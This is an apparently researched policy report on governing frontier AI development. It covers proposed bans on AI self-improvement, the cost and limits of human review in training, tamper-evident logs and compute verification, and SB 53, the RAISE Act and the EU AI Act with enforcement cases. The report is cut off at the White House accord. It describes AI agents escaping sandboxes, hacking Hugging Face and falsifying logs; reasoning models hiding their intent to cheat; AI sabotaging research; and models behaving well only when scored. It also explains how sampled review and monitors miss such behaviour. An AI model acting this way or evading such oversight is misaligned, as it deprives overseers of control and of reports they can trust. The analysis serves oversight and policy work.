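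The demand that humans direct the development of new models has attracted the most political attention. Yoshua Bengio called in September for a ban on fully autonomous self-improvement, according to BOL News' *AI pioneer 'Yoshua Bengio' sparks alarm with call to ban AI self-improvement*. Khanna planned a bill called the Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026) wrote in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that it would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and an agency approved the activity. A British bill would ban superintelligent AI and restrict the work leading up to it, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

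One reason to require a human in the training loop is that AI systems could tamper with the research they do. The essay *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that they could sabotage alignment experiments or poison the training of later models. People who had stopped following the research closely might not notice.

Supporters of these bans disagree about what already exists. Casar said his bill would halt the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", and the announcement, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, added that models can already automate research to build smarter AI. Khanna supports the same bill but says the technology he wants to ban is not yet available. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use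 has the traits they want to prohibit. Whether the technology already exists depends on how much a person must do for the research to count as human.

### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI's role in the company's research and development using a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work had reached AL5.

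A ban on work without any human involvement would therefore have stopped nothing at Anthropic in August, while one that also covered AL4 would have stopped a quarter of its research. Anthropic could have continued most of that research by having someone give instructions more often, whether or not those instructions improved anything.

The 26% figure is also less precise than it looks. Anthropic derived it from its own records, including Slack messages, and had its own models rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that there is no standard method and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of relying on AI to assess AI's work. The figure also doesn't measure how important the work is, since an agent could lead thousands of routine repairs while people made the few decisions that determined what the next model would be like.

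METR's investigation gives some support to that picture. METR studied about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. ETV Bharat reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR found that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, though the pace could accelerate further.

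Anthropic also published figures on how it supervises its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system looked afterwards for problems that develop more slowly. Each week it flagged about 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

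Business Today reports that the second system flagged one or two transcripts in every thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which this system sent people about 50, or roughly one in every one or two million. If they spent an hour on each, the work would take little more than one full-time job. This could still be good supervision if the automated monitors choose the right 50. But a system that hid the worst cases from everyone would also satisfy a law that merely required a human to monitor the agents.

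### What it would cost to read everything

Suppose a company trains a model on 10 million episodes and pays reviewers $50 an hour. These numbers are illustrative, since companies rarely publish such details.

| Human review | Hours | Cost | Time for 1,000 reviewers working 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two minutes on every episode | 333,000 | $17 million | About 8 weeks |
| One hour on every episode | 10 million | $500 million | Nearly 5 years |
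| One hour on a random 1% | 100,000 | $5 million | 2½ weeks |

The cost alone wouldn't stop the largest developers. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $500 million in less than three days. Specialists would cost more than $50 an hour, and it would be hard to find enough of them, but the delay would be a bigger problem than their wages.

In reinforcement learning, the company needs scores for one batch of outputs before it can adjust the model, and the adjusted model then produces the next batch. If the company made an adjustment after every 10,000 episodes, the run would have 1,000 adjustments. Waiting one day for people to score each batch would add almost three years, however many reviewers the company hired. A rival that used automatic scoring would have trained several newer models by then.

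Reviewing each episode for two minutes would be quicker but might not achieve much. That is long enough to judge a short answer about cooking, but an agent's attempt at a programming task may fill hundreds of pages. The reviewer would probably look only at the final result, which the automatic test already checks.

Reading a sample avoids most of the delay, because the company can continue training while people read. But 99% of the episodes then affect the model without anyone having seen them. The sample is good at finding common faults and bad at finding rare ones. If a particular kind of cheating occurs in k episodes, the chance that a 1% sample contains none of them is about

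0.99^k

If there are 500 bad episodes, the chance that reviewers miss them all is less than 1%. For 100 bad episodes it is 37%, and for 10 it is 90%. Reviewers can also read a bad episode without recognising the problem. If they recognise only half of the bad episodes they read, the chance of missing all 100 rises to 61%. Even when they find one, the model may already have learned from the others, so the company would have to decide whether to go back to an earlier version.

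A company can make reviewers more likely to find problems by having software choose suspicious episodes for them to read, as Anthropic does with its agents. Reviewers should still read some random episodes, because otherwise nobody will learn what the software overlooks.

### When human review is only a formality

European law has dealt with a similar problem in decisions about individuals. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Even where an exception applies, people can often demand that a human intervene. European data-protection regulators said in 2018 guidelines that a company can't avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The reviewer must have the authority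 and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant information.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023. Uber had blocked several drivers from its app for alleged fraud, and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court required Uber to provide evidence of what the reviewers had contributed, and found that it hadn't shown their involvement was much more than symbolic. The court also ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company, over some of its automated decisions about drivers.

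SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that someone would repay a loan, and a lender then refused that person credit. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the number was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an AI grader would be making the decisions in a training run if a person signed its results and almost never changed them.

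The drivers could sue because they knew they had lost work, but nobody outside the company finds out when a grader gives a bad score during training. A training rule would therefore need an inspector to look for breaches, and it should put the burden on the company to show that its reviewers made a difference.

Even conscientious reviewers may be unable to do the job. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. Worse, the policies can encourage governments to use faulty algorithms, because a human reviewer makes the algorithms seem safe and can be blamed when they fail. Green would require an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm.

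In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even the most experienced were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion.

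Not every study finds this much deference. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) found that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination did better when people were more accurate than the AI on their own. This counts against a rule on frontier training, because reviewers will be less able to correct the graders as the models become more accurate than the reviewers.

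Companies could fix some of this. They could make reviewers record their own opinion before seeing the AI's score, limit how many cases a person reviews in a day, and forbid them from approving cases in batches. They could also insert episodes with known faults and count how many the reviewers catch, as airports test security staff by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. A reviewer who approves everything might be right, if the model never misbehaves, but the planted faults would show whether the reviewer was paying attention, at least to the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

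### What inspectors could verify

Outsiders know very little about what happens in training. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. An inspector could learn more from several sources of evidence, but no single source would be enough.

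**Tamper-evident logs** record each score, approval and alert in order. Software calculates a short code, called a hash, from each entry and includes it in the next entry. Changing an old entry changes its hash, so it no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. If the company regularly gives the latest hash to a regulator, it can't secretly rewrite the whole log either. But the log can't show whether an entry was true when it was written, or reveal a training run that nobody recorded. An entry with a person's name and the time shows that someone used that person's account, but not that the person read or understood anything.

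**Records of computing use** could help inspectors find the missing runs. Shavit (2023) proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* that AI chips occasionally store a hash of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training history that explained the hashes. Inspectors could repeat parts of the training to check the history. If a secret run used 1% of a company's chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. To draw such a sample, inspectors would first need to know where all the chips were.

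Later proposals combine several methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes checks built into chips, monitoring of data centres from outside the chips, and evidence from the people who work there. Its methods include monitoring network traffic, measuring physical signals from equipment and repeating part of the computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses how to confirm that known chips aren't being used for a large training run, and that test results are genuine.

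These methods are better suited to limits on the amount of training than to rules about human involvement, because a run with careful reviewers could use the same chips for the same time as a run with none. Reinforcement learning is also harder to spot than pretraining, because much of it consists of generating answers, which chips also do when serving customers.

**Resident inspectors** can ask why a company made a decision and whether anyone objected. Stan describes Khanna's proposal to put independent auditors inside every frontier developer and have them report directly to the new agency. METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of what they could learn. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic let METR read a draft of an internal review and passages missing from the public report, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR had even more access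 in its later investigation.

But an inspector who understands a problem may be unable to prove it to anyone else. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's staff were uncertain how to combine it. A regulator that could see the evidence in confidence wouldn't need to publish it or take METR's word for it.

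**Whistleblowers** could report that managers ignored a refusal or told reviewers to hurry, which no log would reliably show. Khanna's bill would also make it a crime for employees to disable logging or safeguards, giving them a strong reason to refuse an instruction to do so. But whistleblowers risk their careers, and some own valuable shares in the company. They can report only what they notice, and fewer people will be in a position to notice anything as AI agents do more of the research.

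### A training rule that Anthropic broke by accident

Many AI researchers already support one restriction on the training loop, though compliance can be hard to verify. They think the automated graders used in reinforcement learning should not see the reasoning that a reasoning model writes out before its answer. Developers read this text, often with another AI, for signs that the model intends to cheat. If a model loses points for writing about cheating, it may learn to stop writing about it and carry on cheating.

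In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when a monitor saw an intention to cheat in its reasoning. When penalised enough, the model continued to cheat but hid its intention. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak and colleagues from several companies and institutes warned that such training could destroy one of the few ways people have to see what a model is planning.

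Anthropic accepted this reasoning but didn't always manage to follow it. In April 2026 it disclosed that a technical error had let the scoring code see Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Human review of the outputs would have been a poor way to find this error, because the outputs could look normal. In a run of 10 million episodes, 8% is 800,000, and a random 1% sample would contain about 8,000 of them. Reviewers could read all 8,000 without noticing anything, but if they also saw what the company had sent to the grader, they could find the error on the first day.

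A sign-off wouldn't have helped much either, because the managers presumably believed they were following the rule and would have signed. A whistleblower couldn't have reported an error that nobody knew about. Inspectors could have confirmed from records of computing use that training had taken place, but to learn what text the grader had read, they would have had to rerun some of the episodes with the original code.

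A complete log of the grader's inputs would be the best evidence. An inspector could search it automatically for reasoning text, or put a distinctive phrase in the reasoning and see whether it turned up in the grader's input. The company could run the same test before training, which might have prevented the error. In this case, a simple automatic check is more useful than a human in the loop, and the human's job is to make sure somebody runs it.

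Even perfect compliance would not guarantee honest reasoning. A model may leave things out of its reasoning without being trained to hide them. Developers can also influence the reasoning indirectly, without showing it to a grader. If they dislike what they read and restart the run with different tasks, they are selecting models partly by their reasoning.

### A version that outsiders could check

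The easiest rule to check would govern the scoring process and the changes that AI agents make to it. Before a run, a named person would approve the scoring rule and specify what information the graders could use. The company would keep a tamper-evident log of the graders' code and inputs. An outside inspector would choose a random sample of episodes for people to review and count how many planted faults the reviewers caught. If they caught too few, or if the log didn't match the approved rule, the company would have to stop the run until it fixed the problem.

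The rule should also forbid AI agents from changing the scoring code, the monitors or the shutdown controls without human approval. This covers part of what Khanna wants, but an inspector could check it more easily than they could check whether a person had "directed" the research. Programmers already keep a history of who changed each piece of code. The inspector could compare that history with the approvals, then ask the people who gave them to explain what they approved.

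Reynolds, in an online comment on how to enforce human-in-the-loop rules, points out that industrial control systems have adjusted their own settings since the mid-1990s. People limit how far and how fast the software may change a setting, so they don't need to approve each change. The comparison supports rules about the scoring process, but the main weakness of such rules is that nobody can measure how misaligned a model is the way an engineer can measure whether an oven is too hot.

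The sampled review in the example would cost about $5 million, plus inspectors and logs. That is small for the largest developers, so they would have more reason to object to the power to stop a run and the loss of secrecy. Those two features would also make the rule hard to satisfy with paperwork alone.

A rule requiring a human in the training loop would catch some alignment failures, especially when a grader often rewards cheating or when an agent weakens the controls on its own training. It would be less effective against behaviour that people like, such as GPT-4o's flattery, and least effective against a model that behaves well whenever someone is scoring it. In that last case, the company could comply in full, with accurate logs and reviewers who saw good behaviour, and the model might still act differently once it was in use.

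## Laws in force for frontier developers, and what breaking them costs

California, New York and the EU have passed laws for frontier developers. These laws mostly require a company to publish its safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. None requires people to score or approve what happens in the training loop. California's law was the first in the United States, and it passed only after the governor had vetoed a stricter bill.

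### What California gave up

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered models that took more than $100 million and more than 10^26 calculations to train. Developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire outside auditors every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The penalty for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to the public could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations.

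OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked legislators to remove the state's power to punish a company before any harm had occurred, and they narrowed it. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Eight California members of Congress, including Ro Khanna, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom to oppose the bill and called the dangers "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued that rules aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", as quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

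Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, had no shutdown requirement, and legislators weakened it further before it passed. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that they did so after lobbying by the technology industry. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, lists the changes made "to address opposition concerns". They included:

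- removing independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- raising the revenue at which the main duties apply from $100 million to $500 million a year
- limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm
- letting companies keep their risk assessments of internally used models from the public and send the state a confidential summary
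- taking whistleblower protection away from contractors.

Anthropic supported SB 53 in this form. Several trade groups still opposed it or wanted more amendments. OpenAI also opposed it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In August 2025, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

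### How a published promise became a legal duty

SB 53's heaviest duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

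The framework must explain how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what precautions it then takes and how it reviews them before release. It must also cover models that only the company's own staff use. When the company releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved.

SB 53 requires a company to "comply with" its own framework. If it doesn't, the attorney general can sue, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity (Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*). Before 2026, a company that ignored its framework mainly risked embarrassment. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

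SB 53's weakness is that the company writes its own framework. The law requires the company to explain how it sets its danger thresholds but doesn't say where they should be, so a company could comply while promising very little. It can also rewrite the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, SB 53 therefore didn't stop Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause.

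The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies' safety practices, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to KQED. SB 53 might even encourage this, because a precise promise is much easier to break than a vague one.

Supporters of SB 53 can reasonably reply that AI companies have much of the relevant expertise and that governments still lack evidence about which precautions work, as *Trust but Verify* says (Ziosi et al., 2026, published by the Carnegie Endowment). The law lets companies choose their precautions, makes them disclose the evidence and gives the government some power to check it. California can later use what it learns to write stricter rules. Several people who worked on *Trust but Verify* have since joined organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the state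 office that receives incident reports.

Their argument depends on checks, and legislators had removed the audits. That leaves the attorney general, whistleblowers, and a state office that receives confidential summaries. The law protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. If the company retaliates, they can sue and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

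### The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI treated the model as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its safety framework. Within days, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53.

OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these in place before the release. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog allegation it violated California’s new AI law* (2026). In its view, a model needed the safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work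 by itself for long periods. It admitted that the framework was "ambiguous" on this point and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model.

The timing of the clarification is awkward for OpenAI, because it interpreted its own rule in its favour while releasing the model that the rule might have delayed. If it had wanted the narrower rule, it could have amended the framework before the release and published its reasons. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against whoever drafted it, but nobody knows whether they would do the same with a safety framework. The good-faith defence wouldn't settle the question, because it protects statements and the allegation is about safeguards.

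The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's published documents, but it couldn't see how OpenAI had tested the model's autonomy or which safeguards were running on the day of release. The attorney general could demand information on both. Fortune wrote that the case might become the first test of the law and expose OpenAI to millions of dollars in fines. But by early December 2026, the attorney general had announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex.

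OpenAI may well have been right about what it meant. But if a company can avoid liability by calling its own wording unclear, SB 53 will be enforceable mainly against companies that write clearly.

### A hack that nobody had to report

SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

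1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

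OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without injuring anyone. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. KQED explains that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

I think the fourth category is less clear than that. The law excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. The agents also falsified parts of their activity logs. The point was worth arguing, though officials could still have decided that this didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

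A report of the attack would have gone to the state but not to the public, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary, but the summary will combine the incidents and leave out the companies' names.

The public therefore depended on what OpenAI agreed to reveal. It let METR and Redwood Research investigate 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed something irregular in May. Mission Local reports that the investigators also agreed not to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

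Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That is plausible, though a mandatory audit might not have found the flaw that let the agents out. Khanna told Mission Local that he did not regret opposing SB 1047 and still preferred federal regulation.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring during training and testing for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This was a real change of position, and the rule would have covered the failure that had just embarrassed the company. But OpenAI had already begun to require much of this monitoring internally, so the amendment would have added little to its own obligations and would have bound its competitors too. OpenAI did not ask for the return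 of outside audits in that statement.

By the start of October, Newsom had signed two bills meant to strengthen safeguards on AI systems. He had also ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*), two years after vetoing a bill that would have required such a switch.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

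New York's RAISE Act started out stricter than SB 53. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also would have required developers to report a model acting on its own initiative, if this gave evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. This reporting requirement might have covered the Hugging Face attack.

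Governor Hochul had the bill weakened, and the final Act resembles SB 53 but gives companies less time to report an incident. According to Ziosi and colleagues, SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois, SB 315.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations; the main duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
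| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same companies as SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |
| EU, AI Act | Companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market; extra duties for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 calculations | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

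The EU's AI Act differs from the American laws in what it requires as well as in the size of the fine. The Act itself requires a developer to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the Commission can treat a framework too weak to do this as a breach, whereas California's attorney general can only ask whether the company did what it had promised.

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. Companies that follow it still write their own frameworks, but the code specifies which dangers they must consider, including loss of control and help with cyberattacks. They must give the AI Office a safety report on each model before its release, and they normally have to involve independent evaluators. They also have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model.

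The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market, which no official can do under SB 53. But the EU's duties apply to models that companies place on its market, so a developer may escape some of them by keeping a dangerous model for internal use. SB 53 handles internal use better, because a company's framework must cover it and the company must send the state a summary of the risks, normally every three months.

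By early December 2026 the Commission had been able to impose these fines for only four months, and it hadn't announced any.

### How large a fine has to be

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

p × F > C

where p is the chance of being penalised for breaking the rule, F is the fine and C is the cost of complying. Consider a company with a run rate of $65 billion, slightly less than Anthropic's in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose its safety framework would make it delay a model by two weeks, and that this would cost it $125 million, or about 5% of its revenue over those two weeks.

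The company takes in $1 million roughly every eight minutes, so California's maximum fine would not deter it from breaking its promise, even if it were certain to be caught. The state would have to prove 125 violations, and win the maximum fine for each, before the fines matched the cost of the delay. Under New York's law, 43 violations would be enough.

In the EU, 3% of $65 billion is $1.95 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. The company would then find it cheaper to comply if

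p > 125 million / 1.95 billion ≈ 6.4%

The European fine therefore deters this company if it expects to pay the maximum more than about once in every 16 violations.

That threshold is too low for a fast-growing company, because the EU calculates the fine from actual turnover in the previous financial year. If the company had taken in $10 billion that year, the maximum fine would be $300 million, and p would have to exceed 42% to deter it. Regulators also often fine less than the maximum. If the fine were one-third of $1.95 billion, p would have to exceed 19%.

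The penalties under SB 1047 would have fallen in between. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, a first violation could have cost the company $100 million, still less than the cost of the delay. A later violation could have cost $300 million.

A $1 million fine can still make companies do the inexpensive things SB 53 requires. If an incident report takes $50,000 of staff time, the fine makes reporting worthwhile whenever the chance of a penalty for not reporting is above 5%. Publishing a framework is also cheap. But the fine is far too small to make a company keep a promise that would seriously delay a model.

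The formula leaves out costs that could matter more than the fine. A finding that a company had broken its own safety promises might frighten customers or help victims sue, and would be especially unwelcome before a share offering. An order to withdraw a model can also be expensive. If the company earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe, three months without that income would cost it $3.25 billion, much more than the largest fine.

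### California sues under older laws

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

The complaint makes two main arguments. The first is that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it tested dangerous models under strict control, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped and failed to follow its own policies. The second is that the testing itself endangered the public. The second argument matters because a company that never claimed to be careful would be harder to sue for deception, but its testing could still be a public nuisance.

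Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also wants civil penalties, which are at most $2,500 per violation under the unfair competition law, but courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh, under this law and a related one on false advertising. This older consumer law could therefore cost an AI developer far more than the law written for AI developers. For the company in the example, 50,000 violations would match the $125 million cost of the delay.

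The complaint says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In September, OpenAI had publicly described only six cases besides the Hugging Face attack. The larger number may include many minor escapes. The complaint accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details and of answering subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

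OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working constructively with the attorney general. It objected that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. The objection has some merit, since Anthropic's and Meta's models have also broken into other organisations' systems. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

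Other states are using similar powers. A group of 15 states led by Iowa's attorney general has demanded information from OpenAI about the attack, and one member, Alabama, issued its own subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026)). Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman in June over ChatGPT's effects on users, seeking up to $10,000 for each violation of its deceptive-practices law, according to PPC Land (2026). By November, at least eight states were suing over such harms.

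These cases will take years, and the courts haven't yet accepted any of California's claims about the attack. But a judge could order OpenAI to secure and monitor its tests, which would go further than SB 53. OpenAI had begun spending heavily on monitoring before California sued, so the lawsuit didn't cause that decision, although fear of one might have.

### What OpenAI promised in 2025

California and Delaware have another way to influence OpenAI. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to reorganise to raise money more easily. Its non-profit parent held charitable assets in California and was incorporated in Delaware, so the attorneys general of both states could have gone to court to block the plan. They used this power to negotiate. On 28 October Bonta announced that he had secured concessions to ensure, among other things, that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney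 General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said the same day that she wouldn't object to the reorganisation.

OpenAI agreed that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. The non-profit's safety committee can require precautions and stop a release. The company must also notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

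If OpenAI abolished the committee or took away its powers, the attorneys general could ask a court to enforce the agreement. They would find it harder to act if the committee kept its powers but never used them. The agreement doesn't say which test results should stop a model, so the committee has to decide.

Neither state had announced any action to enforce the agreement by early December 2026. A coalition including the non-profit Economic Security Project has asked Bonta to evaluate whether OpenAI is keeping its commitments and whether its governance protects against conflicts of interest. Bonta opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, pointed out that the agreement already required a committee to review each model's safety and security.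 The committee's records could show whether it knew about the escapes in May and what it did about them.

The states got these concessions because OpenAI needed their consent. The power to halt a release was worth more than any fine available under SB 53, and OpenAI granted it without either state proving a violation. Few other companies will need such consent. Anthropic and Google's AI business don't belong to a charity, so the attorneys general can't ask them for the same promises.

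### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices anywhere in the United States. If a company tells customers that it closely monitors its models and doesn't, the FTC can sue without an AI law. On 30 September 2026, a senior official confirmed that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers over the dangers their technology might pose to consumers. Singh's Reuters report, *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, calls the investigation the first official US enforcement action to look into rogue AI agents.

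The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and answer questions. It generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice under its basic law, but it can obtain an order and then seek large penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook, now Meta, accepted a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges of violating it. Such orders often require regular assessments by an outside body for 20 years. An FTC order could therefore require an AI company to undergo the kind of outside audit that California's legislators removed from SB 53.

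The FTC's investigation had produced no public charges by early December. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes how it began while the White House was asking the same companies to accept voluntary standards. A deception case would also have to be based on something a company had said. An AI developer could reduce the risk of such a case by keeping its safety promises or by making fewer of them.

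## Federal proposals in the United States: audits, licences and the power to block a model

Court orders and FTC settlements usually come after something has gone wrong. In the second half of 2026, members of Congress drafted bills that would let the federal government stop a dangerous model before it caused harm, while President Trump preferred to ask the companies for voluntary commitments.

### The White House accord

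On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Jensen Huang (Nvidia). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

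Each company promised to have:

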